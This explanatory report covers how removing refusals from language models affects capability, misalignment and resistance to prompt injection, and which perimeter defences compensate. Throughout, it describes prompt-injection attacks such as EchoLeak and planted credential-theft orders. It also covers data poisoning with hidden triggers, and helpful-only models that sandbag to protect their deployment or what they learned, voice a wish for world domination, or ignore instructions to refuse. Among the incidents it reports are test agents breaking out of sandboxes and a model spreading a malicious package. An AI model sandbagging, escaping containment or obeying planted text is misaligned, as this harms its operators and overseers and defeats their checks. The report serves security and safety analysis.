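A model that keeps more of its original abilities when its safety training is removed is usually more useful to an attacker. Halloran had the models write jailbreaks against other models. One small Qwen model succeeded against a Llama model on 47.9% of goals in its original form and 65.0% after ablation. After fine-tuning, it succeeded on only 42.7%, even though it had lost most of its refusals.

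Halloran used only one fine-tuning recipe, and it consisted mostly of training on an unrelated task, which probably caused some of the damage. But Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern with different training. The quality of their fine-tuned models' answers to harmless questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while ablation made almost no difference.

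Ablation consistently lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues found drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a drop of 7.1 points, although scores on three other standard tests changed by no more than a point. TruthfulQA's questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse, so removing refusals might affect these answers more than others.

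In legal work, ablation made some answers more complete. The courts study found that 12.3% of the original model's summaries of criminal cases toned down the facts, compared with 3.7% after ablation. The original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence.

Since ablation leaves most test scores unchanged, some researchers treat an ablated model as the original model without its refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a comparison of safety training across languages, uses ablated models as its control group for this reason. Fine-tuning would introduce new data, and any difference between the models might come from that data rather than the missing refusals.

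Removing a model's refusals appears to change its other behaviour too. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), two models and their ablated versions made 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, so any change was a side effect. The ablated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both ablated models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own decisions. Gemma's stated confidence fell very slightly, while Qwen's rose by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the models showed any skill at the task, so the extra optimism was a change in disposition rather than better judgement.

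Fafuła also found that the ablated Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions, and repeated that part of the experiment with the correct file. Anyone who downloads a modified model could have the same problem, and some reported side effects of ablation may be caused by packaging errors.

The changes can be more consequential in agents, where a single edit to remove refusals can make one model less likely to act against its operator and another more likely. In *ToolAlignBench* (2026), agents came across evidence of wrongdoing in an organisation's documents. The original Gemma model contacted outsiders in 43.4% of cases and the ablated version in 6.9%. The rate fell from 27.5% to 0.3% for a Mistral model but hardly changed for a Llama model. Leaking and tampering with data became less common in Gemma and Mistral, while overall misbehaviour increased by 40% in Llama and 22%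 in a Qwen coding model.

### Do security teams get a better tool?

Fewer refusals, which many security teams want, don't always help them complete more work. Zabihi and Pelaseyed compared ordinary and ablated versions of recent DeepSeek and GLM models on two sets of security tasks. Three of the four comparisons showed no clear difference. In the fourth, which involved triggering known software flaws, the ablated GLM model solved 36 of 120 tasks and the ordinary one solved 22. A review of excerpts from the ordinary models' failed runs found no refusals that would explain the gap, though the excerpts didn't cover all of the models' output. In tests by outside providers, which used different set-ups, the ordinary GLM model ranked higher than the ablated one.

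In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) found larger effects, again in different directions. An uncensored Gemma model completed 14.0% of security tasks, compared with 0.7% for the original. Uncensored Gemma models also did better at ordinary programming, so the lack of refusals can't fully explain the improvement. An ablated Qwen model did worse than the original (2.0% against 5.3%), and an ablated Llama model could not use its tools correctly. A team that switches models to avoid refusals needs to check that the new model can still do the tasks.

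### Existing helpful-only models

Until recently nobody had closely studied how helpful-only models behave. In 2026 researchers from the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, examined five models with their refusals removed. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3 32B, and an ablated Qwen 3.5.

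| Behaviour | Where the fellows found it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Often severe in Jinx; milder in Sonnet 4 and the ablated Qwen |
| Supporting users' delusions | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and the ablated Qwen |
| Regret after complying | Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 |
| Complying despite an instruction to refuse | Most of the models |
| More sandbagging than the ordinary version | Opus 4.5 |
| Remaining refusals | Often in Sonnet 4.5; sometimes in Opus 4.5 |

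Emergent misalignment occurs when bad behaviour learned from training on a narrow subject spreads to unrelated ones. When the fellows asked Jinx open-ended questions, it suggested dangerous or criminal acts, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally invented instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Training a model not to refuse could easily produce such a wish, which could be dangerous in a very capable model.

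Researchers only partly understand why such behaviour spreads. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a model can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming malicious in general, but that becoming malicious in general seems to be a more stable and efficient solution. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, training on bad advice strengthens internal features associated with malicious characters, and these features help cause the behaviour. Training a model to comply with harmful requests might work similarly, if the model learns to imitate a character who would agree to them.

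When users asked Jinx or Sonnet 4.5 about a harmful answer they had just given, the models often rejected it as inappropriate. This suggests the training changed their answers more than the character they express.

The fellows gave the models a system prompt that told them to refuse harmful requests. Most of the models still complied with such requests, although they could follow other system prompts. An organisation that wanted a compliant model for one team and a more restricted one for another could therefore not rely on written instructions to restrict the second.

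Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The fellows gave the models simple arithmetic problems, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in their instructions. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often dismissed the situation as an evaluation. The helpful-only version reasoned that the goal took priority over accuracy and gave wrong answers much more often. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary versions, or less.

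Removing refusals can also expose biases that the refusals hid. When asked about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the ordinary Qwen 3.5 refused some questions and followed the party's line on 72.5% of the questions. The ablated version stopped refusing, but 96.5% of its answers followed the party's line.

To find the cause of these faults, the fellows trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. These models developed many of the same faults, and their misalignment generally increased as training went on. As a control, the fellows repeated the fine-tuning but replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment. The faults therefore seem to come from the examples of harmful compliance rather than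 from additional training itself.

Training base models directly to comply often produced more misalignment than retraining models that had already learned to be harmless. The amount of misalignment also depended on which model wrote the training examples, even when every answer was harmful.

### Which changes matter for security?

Greater compliance matters most for misuse, since it removes an obstacle for a malicious employee or anyone who steals an account. The risk is greater if the model also ignores instructions to refuse, because the operator then has to enforce every limit from outside the model. Emergent misalignment could cause harm even without a malicious user, if an agent took harmful actions as well as giving bad advice.

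Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can undermine the tests that laboratories build helpful-only models for. If the results understate a model's ability to plan an attack, the laboratory may release a dangerous system with too few safeguards.

An agent that no longer reports wrongdoing to outsiders is more secure from its operator's point of view, because confidential files stay inside the organisation. But if the operator is the wrongdoer, the change removes a possible check on misuse.

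Support for delusions is harder to classify. It mainly endangers vulnerable users, but an agent that accepts absurd claims from its user might also accept them from a hostile document. The fellows did not test this, and whether such models are easier to hijack is a separate question.

Most of the other changes affect the quality of the model's answers. A lower knowledge score, a colder tone, expressions of regret after answering, factual errors and political bias give an attacker no new way to exploit the model. The errors and bias could still seriously mislead an intelligence analyst who relies on its summaries.

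### Are these faults of crude removal?

A developer could reply that the worst results come from small models, rough fine-tuning and anonymous downloads, and that careful training avoids many of them. OpenAI's tests of the helpful-only GPT-4o support this view. The model gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. OpenAI found no general misalignment like that of Jinx.

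Later training could still make this model misaligned. When OpenAI fine-tuned it on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as the version with safety training did. In a separate experiment, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini for giving false information or writing insecure code, and a helpful-only version became the most misaligned. An organisation that adapts a helpful-only model to its own work may therefore need to check it again afterwards.

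There is also evidence that security teams don't need such broad removal. *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared several methods on small Qwen models. It scored the models from 0 to 1 on authorised security tasks and measured how often they complied with harmful requests outside those tasks.

| Method | Security score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.46 | 10% |
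| Ablation of one direction | 0.50 | 47% |
| Ablation of four directions | 0.51 | 10% |
| Training on the permitted security tasks | 0.87 | 13% |

Ablating one direction brought little benefit and made the models much more willing to do harm. Training them on the permitted work nearly doubled their security score, while harmful compliance rose only from 10% to 13%. That increase is a single answer, because the harm test used only ten requests on each of three models. The models were also far smaller than those a security firm would normally use. But the result suits such a firm, which needs a model to be competent at particular tasks rather than willing to do everything.

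Some organisations need a model that refuses nothing, and for them the fellows tried character training. They wrote a constitution describing a coherent helpful-only assistant, then trained models on questions about that character and on harmful requests. They also trained some models on invented documents based on the constitution.

This repaired several faults without bringing back refusals. Compared with models that had only learned to comply, the new models showed less emergent misalignment, expressed less regret and were less biased on Chinese politics. They were also more likely to refuse when the system prompt told them to, which restores some of the operator's control. The fellows looked for hidden triggers that might bring back the misalignment and found none that worked consistently.

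Other faults remained. The models still often supported users' delusions, even though the fellows had trained them not to. They sometimes described themselves as ordinary harmless assistants, and they behaved worse when they had to answer without reasoning first. The fellows also had to specify many of the desired behaviours one by one, so a developer using this method may miss faults that nobody has thought to look for.

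The training stage that used invented documents made models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, more often than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only models. They sometimes did so even when nobody had given them a goal, and their reasoning cited a wish to be deployed or to avoid losing what they had learned. These models were also the most consistent in their helpful-only character and very rarely expressed regret, so a laboratory that judged them by conversation alone could easily trust their test scores too much.

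## Does a model that refuses less also get hijacked more easily?

A model that refuses less is probably easier to hijack when the attacker wants something plainly harmful, because a refusal can stop an agent that has already begun to obey a planted instruction. But an attacker can also do a lot of damage with ordinary actions such as forwarding a file, and refusals do little to prevent those. It is harder to tell whether removing refusals also weakens a model's separate ability to ignore instructions from the wrong source. Nobody seems to have published a sound test of this, which would require attacking the same working agent before and after the removal, so most of the evidence is indirect.

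### Refusal as a last check

A planted order to do something forbidden, such as writing malware, works only if the agent treats it as an instruction and then does not refuse to carry it out.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, compared planted tasks that a model would normally refuse with ones it wouldn't. Of the 185 tasks, 86 were harmless, such as checking grammar, and 99 broke the usual policies, for example by asking for help with fraud. On Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, the harmless tasks succeeded 48.44% of the time and the forbidden ones 13.29%. About a third of the forbidden tasks never succeeded, however the attacker worded them, but eight succeeded more than half the time.

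Cui and colleagues credit the difference to safety training. They also measured how much of the model's attention stayed on its original instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In realistic applications, the score was 0.693 with no attack. Simply worded attacks reduced it to 0.466 for harmless tasks and 0.507 for forbidden ones. The forbidden tasks drew away about 82% as much attention as the harmless ones but, across the whole study, succeeded only 27% as often. We would expect this pattern if the model took up both kinds of task and then refused many of the forbidden ones, although attention is only a rough guide to what a model is doing.

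A simple formula gives an idea of how much this last check is worth:

attack success rate = s × (1 − h × r)

Here s is the share of planted instructions that the agent takes up, h is the share of those that involve something forbidden, and r is the chance that the model refuses a forbidden one. Removing all refusals sets r to zero, so the success rate rises to s. In the Llama 3 results, r is about 0.73. An attacker who asked only for forbidden things would succeed about 3.6 times as often once refusals were removed. If only one planted instruction in ten involved something forbidden, the success rate would rise by about 8%.

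How much an attacker would gain from the missing refusals depends on what they ask for. An attacker who wants the agent to write malware would gain a great deal, but one who wants the analyst's files would gain nothing, because they can already request them in ordinary words.

The formula assumes that forbidden and harmless instructions are otherwise equally persuasive, and that removing refusals doesn't change s. If removing them also raises s, every kind of attack becomes easier, including the order to forward files.

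### Attacks that give a model nothing to refuse

Agents rarely refuse planted instructions openly, even malicious ones. Nguyen and colleagues planted instructions telling agents to steal credentials, create administrator accounts and install back doors. On average, 19.6% of these attacks succeeded, and no model refused in more than 1% of runs. GPT-5 refused in 0.0% of runs, and attacks on it succeeded 26.3% of the time. It often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the job, and still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

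If open refusals stopped at most one attack in a hundred, removing them could let through at most one more in a hundred. The effect might be larger, because a model may silently skip an order because it is harmful, and Nguyen and colleagues would not have counted that as a refusal. But refusal training also seems to carry over poorly from chat to agents. Llama 3.1 models that decline to give advice on a harmful task will often carry out the same task when they have tools.

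Some planted text leaves the user's task in place but changes a decision within it. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average against models with no added defence. Suppose the analyst asks an agent to order from the cheapest supplier on an approved list, and a web page falsely claims that the cheapest one has left the list. The agent still uses the expected tools to place an order, but it chooses a different supplier, as the attacker wanted. Because the order isn't dangerous, training the model to refuse dangerous requests would give it no reason to refuse.

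A model that refuses most harmful requests can still be hijacked. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to nearly all the harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, but professional testers could often hijack it in a browser.

### Can compliance spread from users to attackers?

Training a model to comply with every request might also teach it to follow instructions from anyone, which would raise s. The study of helpful-only models gives some reason to worry about this. Most of those models complied with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, so they followed the user over the developer. But they could follow other system prompts, which suggests that the failure was specific to refusing.

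The results for ablation are mixed too. Safety guidelines in the standing instructions stopped an ablated Llama 2 model from complying with most harmful requests, but made almost no difference to an ablated Qwen model.

Training a model to be more obedient can make it harder to hijack, if the training rewards obedience to the right source. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes training Llama 3.1 8B to follow its system prompt more reliably and testing it on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while using simulated services such as email and banking. Attacks succeeded 4.24% of the time before the training and 0.91% afterwards, and a further round of preference training reduced this to zero. The model also completed more of its users' tasks under attack than it had originally. The improvement is modest because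 the starting rate was already low, but attacks would have succeeded more often after the training if any training in compliance made a model comply with attackers.

Models can also be trained specifically to resist planted instructions, and a developer could in principle keep that training when it removes refusals. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a successor to SecAlign, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2% for Qwen3.6-27B. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that puts the attack in the result of a single simulated tool call, the rate fell from 22.9% to 2.3%. Task completion on AgentDojo dropped by only about two percentage points.

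Cui and colleagues tested two such methods on Llama 3 with a smaller set of planted tasks. The table shows how often each kind succeeded.

| Training against injections | Harmless planted tasks | Forbidden planted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.56% | 13.99% |
| SecAlign | 15.66% | 2.10% |
| StruQ | 0.59% | 0.36% |

With StruQ, harmless tasks succeeded almost as rarely as forbidden ones, so refusals added very little protection. A customer whose model had this kind of resistance would therefore lose little protection against hijacking by removing refusals, as long as the resistance remained.

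That condition matters because nobody in these experiments trained the resistant models to comply afterwards. Both behaviours are stored in the same weights, so a developer that removes refusals after training against injections could weaken the model's resistance without noticing. A developer that removes refusals first and trains against injections last has some reason for confidence that the resistance will hold.

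### Do refusal and resistance share machinery?

Whether a model refuses an instruction depends mostly on what the instruction asks for, while whether it resists a prompt injection should depend on where the instruction came from. If the model computes these separately, an edit that removes refusal could leave resistance to injection intact.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the second signal in *Readable Before Actionable*. They gave models pairs of messages containing the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76". In one message the user asked the model to execute the command, and in the other to summarize a note that contained it. They then trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the command was an instruction or just data.

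The researchers scored the classifier by how often it ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.924 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B, even when they reversed the link between formatting and role so that formatting would mislead it. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

The signal is present before a model is trained to be an assistant. In the same plain format, the score was 0.912 for the Qwen base model and 0.948 for the finished assistant. A base model has had no refusal training, so a model evidently doesn't need it to represent whether a command is an instruction or data. Removing refusals is therefore less likely to erase the distinction.

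However, a model may represent the difference between instructions and data and still fail to act on it. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent hijacking by editing the model's activity along the direction that separates the two. This barely changed the success rate of AgentDojo attacks delivered through Slack messages, which was originally 34.6%. Editing along a different direction, calculated by comparing hijacked runs with runs that resisted, reduced the rate to 21.2%.

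The directions that worked were also specific to the place where the attack appeared. One derived from attacks in tool results reduced their success rate from 85.2% to 15.4% but had almost no effect on attacks in Slack or in the agent's stored memory. By contrast, removing a single direction disables much of a model's refusal across many subjects. Resistance to injections seems to be more scattered, which may make it harder to remove by accident with one edit. Fine-tuning is a greater concern because it adjusts weights throughout the model.

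Training a model to disregard harm could also make it easier to hijack. Ye and colleagues, who described role confusion, argued that current models resist injections mainly by recognising typical attacks and only weakly by tracking who wrote the text. Typical attacks ask for passwords or secret files, and a model may recognise them partly because they look harmful. If so, resistance to injections depends on some of the same judgments about content as refusal does, and models that rely less on knowing the source of an instruction could lose more of that resistance.

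### Would the model notice that someone was manipulating it?

Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago's business school, raised a related worry in a *Financial Times* investigation into models without safeguards. He said a model that had never seen dangerous material might be too naive to detect that someone was manipulating it for malicious ends.

He warned about removing dangerous material from the training data. A model that loses its refusals after training has already learned what attacks look like, and the earlier evidence on internal activity suggests it usually still represents harmful requests as harmful. His argument therefore applies more strongly to models trained on filtered data than to most privileged deployments.

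Noticing an attack doesn't ensure that a model will resist it, either. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a blog post by a security researcher, describes a small experiment in which language models sorted 18 security log entries. Eight of the entries contained planted instructions to treat an attack as routine. One reasoning model accurately described a planted instruction to suppress alerts, then followed it with 90% confidence. A 32-billion-weight security model identified an attempt to steal a password file but labelled it as merely informational, as the attacker had asked. Neither model had been ablated.

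### Narrow models and JATMO

Training a model for only one task might avoid much of the problem, since a model that never learned to follow instructions in general should be less likely to follow an attacker's. Piet and colleagues proposed a method for this called JATMO ("Jack of All Trades, Master of One"). A developer trains a base model on examples of one task that contain no instructions, such as a set of product reviews followed by a summary. In early tests, these models did their task well and rarely obeyed planted instructions, but the attacks were simple.

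Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested stronger attacks. They trained three small base models on 1,500 examples of review summaries and attacked them with prompts based on HOUYI, a system that combines and varies attacks to find ones that work. The attacker wanted the model to either add a particular word to its summary or reveal the date.

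| Model | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, JATMO | 9.68% |
| Llama 2 7B, JATMO | 11.11% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B, JATMO | 25.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the same summaries | 100% |

Every attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked even though it had been through safety training, while most attacks failed on the JATMO models, which had not. Refusal training clearly didn't protect the JATMO models, and neither of the attacker's goals was something a model would refuse. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a different and much larger model, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the difference came from JATMO.

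Some attacks still worked on the JATMO models, especially ones that mixed languages or mentioned code. Suri and McCrae suggest that tutorials and question-and-answer sites in the pretraining data teach base models to follow instructions. The log experiment by Wolf Solutions is consistent with this. A security-focused base model tried to follow all eight injections when run at full precision. It had seemed to resist them all in another software set-up, but only because its output was garbled.

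Suri and McCrae also found that the models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. This is weak evidence of a real trade-off because they tested only four models. One of them, GPT-3.5, also wrote the reference summaries used for scoring, which probably inflated its quality score.

JATMO offers little reassurance that a helpful-only model would resist hijacking, because it protects a model by limiting its ability to follow instructions, while helpful-only training produces a model that follows nearly all of them. JATMO may suit an agency that needs only a summarizer, but not an analyst who wants an agent that can search, write code and send email.

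### Tests on the same model before and after

The cleanest test would take an agent that resists prompt injections well, remove only its refusals, and run both versions on a benchmark such as AgentDojo. No such result seems to have been published, although one could exist in a developer's system card or in work on harmless fine-tuning. Researchers have compared models with and without refusals on knowledge, truthfulness, security work and willingness to report wrongdoing, but in those experiments no outsider tried to take control of the model.

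Wolf Solutions tested an ablated version of Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a model for security analysts, against the ordinary assistant version. The ordinary version obeyed all eight injections. The ablated one gave the same empty verdict for every log entry, hostile or not, with 0% confidence. The blogger concluded that ablation had destroyed the model's ability to analyse anything, but its file was also far more compressed than the others, at about 4.9 gigabytes against 16. Either change could have broken it. Because the ablated model couldn't do its job, the test doesn't show whether it is easier to hijack, though counting only obeyed injections would give it a perfect security score.

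Comparing two working models can also mislead. David and Gervais, who compared original and uncensored models as security agents, caution that an uncensored version may differ from the original in compression, input format or additional training. In their larger Gemma pair, the uncensored version completed far more tasks even though neither version refused any, so something other than refusal must have changed. If attackers had hijacked the uncensored version more often, the reason might have been that it was better at using its tools.

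The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data is just as uncertain. Many organisations fine-tune models on their own documents, which can accidentally weaken refusals and so might also weaken resistance to injections. Every attack succeeded against Suri and McCrae's GPT-3.5 model after it was trained on harmless summaries, but they give no result for the model before that training, so it may have been just as easy to hijack from the start.

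### DeepSeek and the American models

Without a direct test, people may turn to comparisons between developers. In the best-known comparison, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It reported that agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it evaluated, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious planted instructions as agents using leading American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

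DeepSeek's model was therefore both less likely to refuse and easier to hijack. One may have caused the other, but the models also differed in pretraining, size and how their developers trained them to use tools. By then, American developers had put a lot of work into training their models to resist planted instructions, which alone could explain why their agents were harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues likewise attributed differences in their public competition mainly to model family and training method.

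A developer's newer models may also behave differently, and results depend on the attacks used. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks worked less than 10% of the time on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro with no added defence. A filter called PIGuard stopped all of those attacks, but AutoDojo's own attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time despite the filter, more often than the fixed attacks had without it.

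Test conditions can also change how often attacks succeed against a single model. AutoDojo's attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in a simulated bank succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in one agent program and repeated them in two others, with the same model and task, where only 22.4% worked again. Their lowest attack success rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that stopped early because they reached a spending limit, and they warn against treating it as evidence that the model resists attacks.

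Comparing models from different developers can't show on its own whether refusal training affects resistance to hijacking, even if every model is tested with the same software, tasks and limits. A laboratory with the money and staff to train refusals well will usually also train its models to resist planted instructions. Models that are better at refusing would then tend to be better at resisting hijacking even if neither ability affected the other, and adding more models to the comparison would not solve this problem.

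## Can perimeter defences make up for the loss?

An organisation that uses a model with fewer safeguards can put protections around it, such as an isolated network or a rule that a person must approve every email. These perimeter defences can make up for much of the loss when the danger is an action the model takes. For example, a network with no outside connection keeps files inside even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. The defences help much less when the danger is in what the model writes, because network isolation and permissions can't detect a false summary.

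### Ways into a protected network

An attacker without an account can still get text to an agent, most easily by email. In June 2025 the company Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass confidential data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, but the researchers got past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

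Hostile material can also reach networks that have no internet connection. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware, known as Agent.btz, spread to classified systems. USB drives can also carry data out. The security company ESET reported in 2024 that a group it calls GoldenJackal had used them to steal files from isolated computers at a government organisation in Europe. In both cases the attackers had to get a program onto the isolated machines, but an attacker who targets the analyst's agent needs only a document, and the agency deliberately collects foreign documents.

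An attacker could also reach the model before the agency installs it, by planting text in its training data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase, and that the number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. The gibberish was harmless, and there is no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a model that a military uses. But a hidden trigger would be hard to find. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a think-tank paper on AI in national security, cites an experiment in which models with hidden triggers passed standard safety tests and kept the triggers through further safety training.

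Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the attacker was one of the company's own models, Mythos 5. The model was taking part in a hacking exercise and had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. It published a malicious package in a public registry from which programmers download ready-made software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, including one belonging to a security company that scans such packages for malware. The model collected login details there and used them to get further into the company's systems, although it had never set out to attack that company.

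Other attackers log in with the stolen credentials of legitimate users. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, writes in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that Chinese campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have succeeded this way. She warns that the same technique could give attackers access to AI systems inside the Pentagon, or to the companies that adapt those systems for it.

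Insiders already have a login, and one may have helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat had used Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to the report, one member worked for a contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's earlier practices. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web) adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

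No single defence covers all of these routes.

| Defence | What it mainly stops | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Files going to an outside address | Documents, software and people the organisation lets in | No live information; slow updates |
| Identity checks | Use by strangers | Stolen logins, insiders, planted text | Delays and fewer users |
| Limited permissions | Actions outside the agent's job | Harm done within its job | Staff do more of the work |
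| Customer-run filters | Familiar attacks and open misuse | New or disguised attacks | False alarms |
| Human approval | Actions that look wrong | Actions that look ordinary | Staff time |
| Separating commands from data | Planted orders that would change the agent's actions | False content; misuse by the user | Some tasks fail; more computing |

### Network isolation

If the analyst's agent obeys a planted order to send files to an outside address, an isolated network blocks the transfer regardless of how the model was trained. This works only if the network is actually isolated, and two developers discovered in July 2026 that theirs was not.

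OpenAI (2026) tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, with reduced refusals on cybersecurity requests and without the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a link to an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. In remarks to TIME listed by the AI Now Institute, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf objected that an environment with such a link was never truly sealed, and called sandboxes (isolated test environments) "notoriously insecure".

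Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations in six of them. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet connection open, so the models didn't have to break out. They used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. The models still had their safety training but ran without the usual filters, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. Without the filters, Anthropic was relying largely on the network's configuration for protection, as it concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

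No outsider had hijacked the models in either case. They were taking tests that reward persistence, so an agent that summarizes reports is unlikely to attack its own network unprompted. But an attacker who had hijacked the agent could order it to look for a way out. An agency therefore can't assume that a network that has been safe for running ordinary software is safe for running a capable model.

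Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real work begins, and to allow no outside connection by default except the one to the model. That advice suits a model running in the developer's cloud. A classified network that hosts its own copy can close that connection too, but then the developer can't reach the model.

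### Updating an isolated model

Anthropic described this problem in court in spring 2026 while contesting its designation as a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems. In a filing reported by Newsday, it said it can't manipulate Claude once the model is running in classified military networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company said it had no visibility into the model after deployment, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch".

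Anthropic was arguing about control, but a developer that can't reach a model can't repair it either. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. If an agency ran an isolated copy of a similar assistant, the flaw would remain until someone brought in a new version, tested it and installed it. The agency would also have to learn of the flaw, which is harder if the developer can't see attacks on the isolated copy.

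A frozen model becomes easier to attack over time. Attackers can't practise on a copy inside a classified network, but they may be able to use a public version with the same or similar weights. In Gray Swan's public competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. A fix to the public model may also alert attackers to a weakness that the isolated model still has.

The agency could open a channel for updates, but an attacker who breached the developer could use it to deliver a tampered model. Bringing updates in by hand prevents live attacks through that channel but slows each update. OpenAI has instead promised to run its military models only in its own cloud, where it can keep updating its filters. A customer that chooses isolation needs its own staff to track new attacks and test each replacement model. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon can test models before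 deployment, but those tests can't cover attacks invented afterwards.

### Identity checks

Identity checks stop strangers from using a privileged model and let the organisation trace misuse to an account, but they don't stop instructions planted in content the model reads. In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot could read the confidential files because the employee had permission to.

Even against strangers, the checks weaken as more people gain access. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people in those companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. If each authorised person had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking their access or losing control of it, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 63% with 1,000 people and about 95%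 with 3,000. The individual risk is invented and the failures wouldn't be fully independent, but careful vetting of each person can't keep a large programme secure on its own.

Vetting is also a poor predictor of what people will do later. Eoyang gives the example of a disgruntled service member who asks an AI system for a plan to evade security and sell classified data. A public model would probably refuse. If the military has removed that refusal, its login system will let the request through, because the person is who they claim to be. Catching the misuse would require recording requests and having a person or program review them. This monitoring would delay legitimate users and reduce everyone's privacy.

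### Limited permissions

The most dependable way to limit a hijacked agent is to give it few powers. An agent that can read foreign reports but has no access to email can't forward anything, however persuasive the planted order. Willison has described three powers that allow data theft when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Taking away any one prevents that kind of theft, though an agent that can't send information out could still delete or alter files.

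In an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C similarly advises using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. When a model processes text from an outside party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the analyst's agent would lose access to the analyst's other files as soon as it opened the foreign report, because the report's author has no right to see them.

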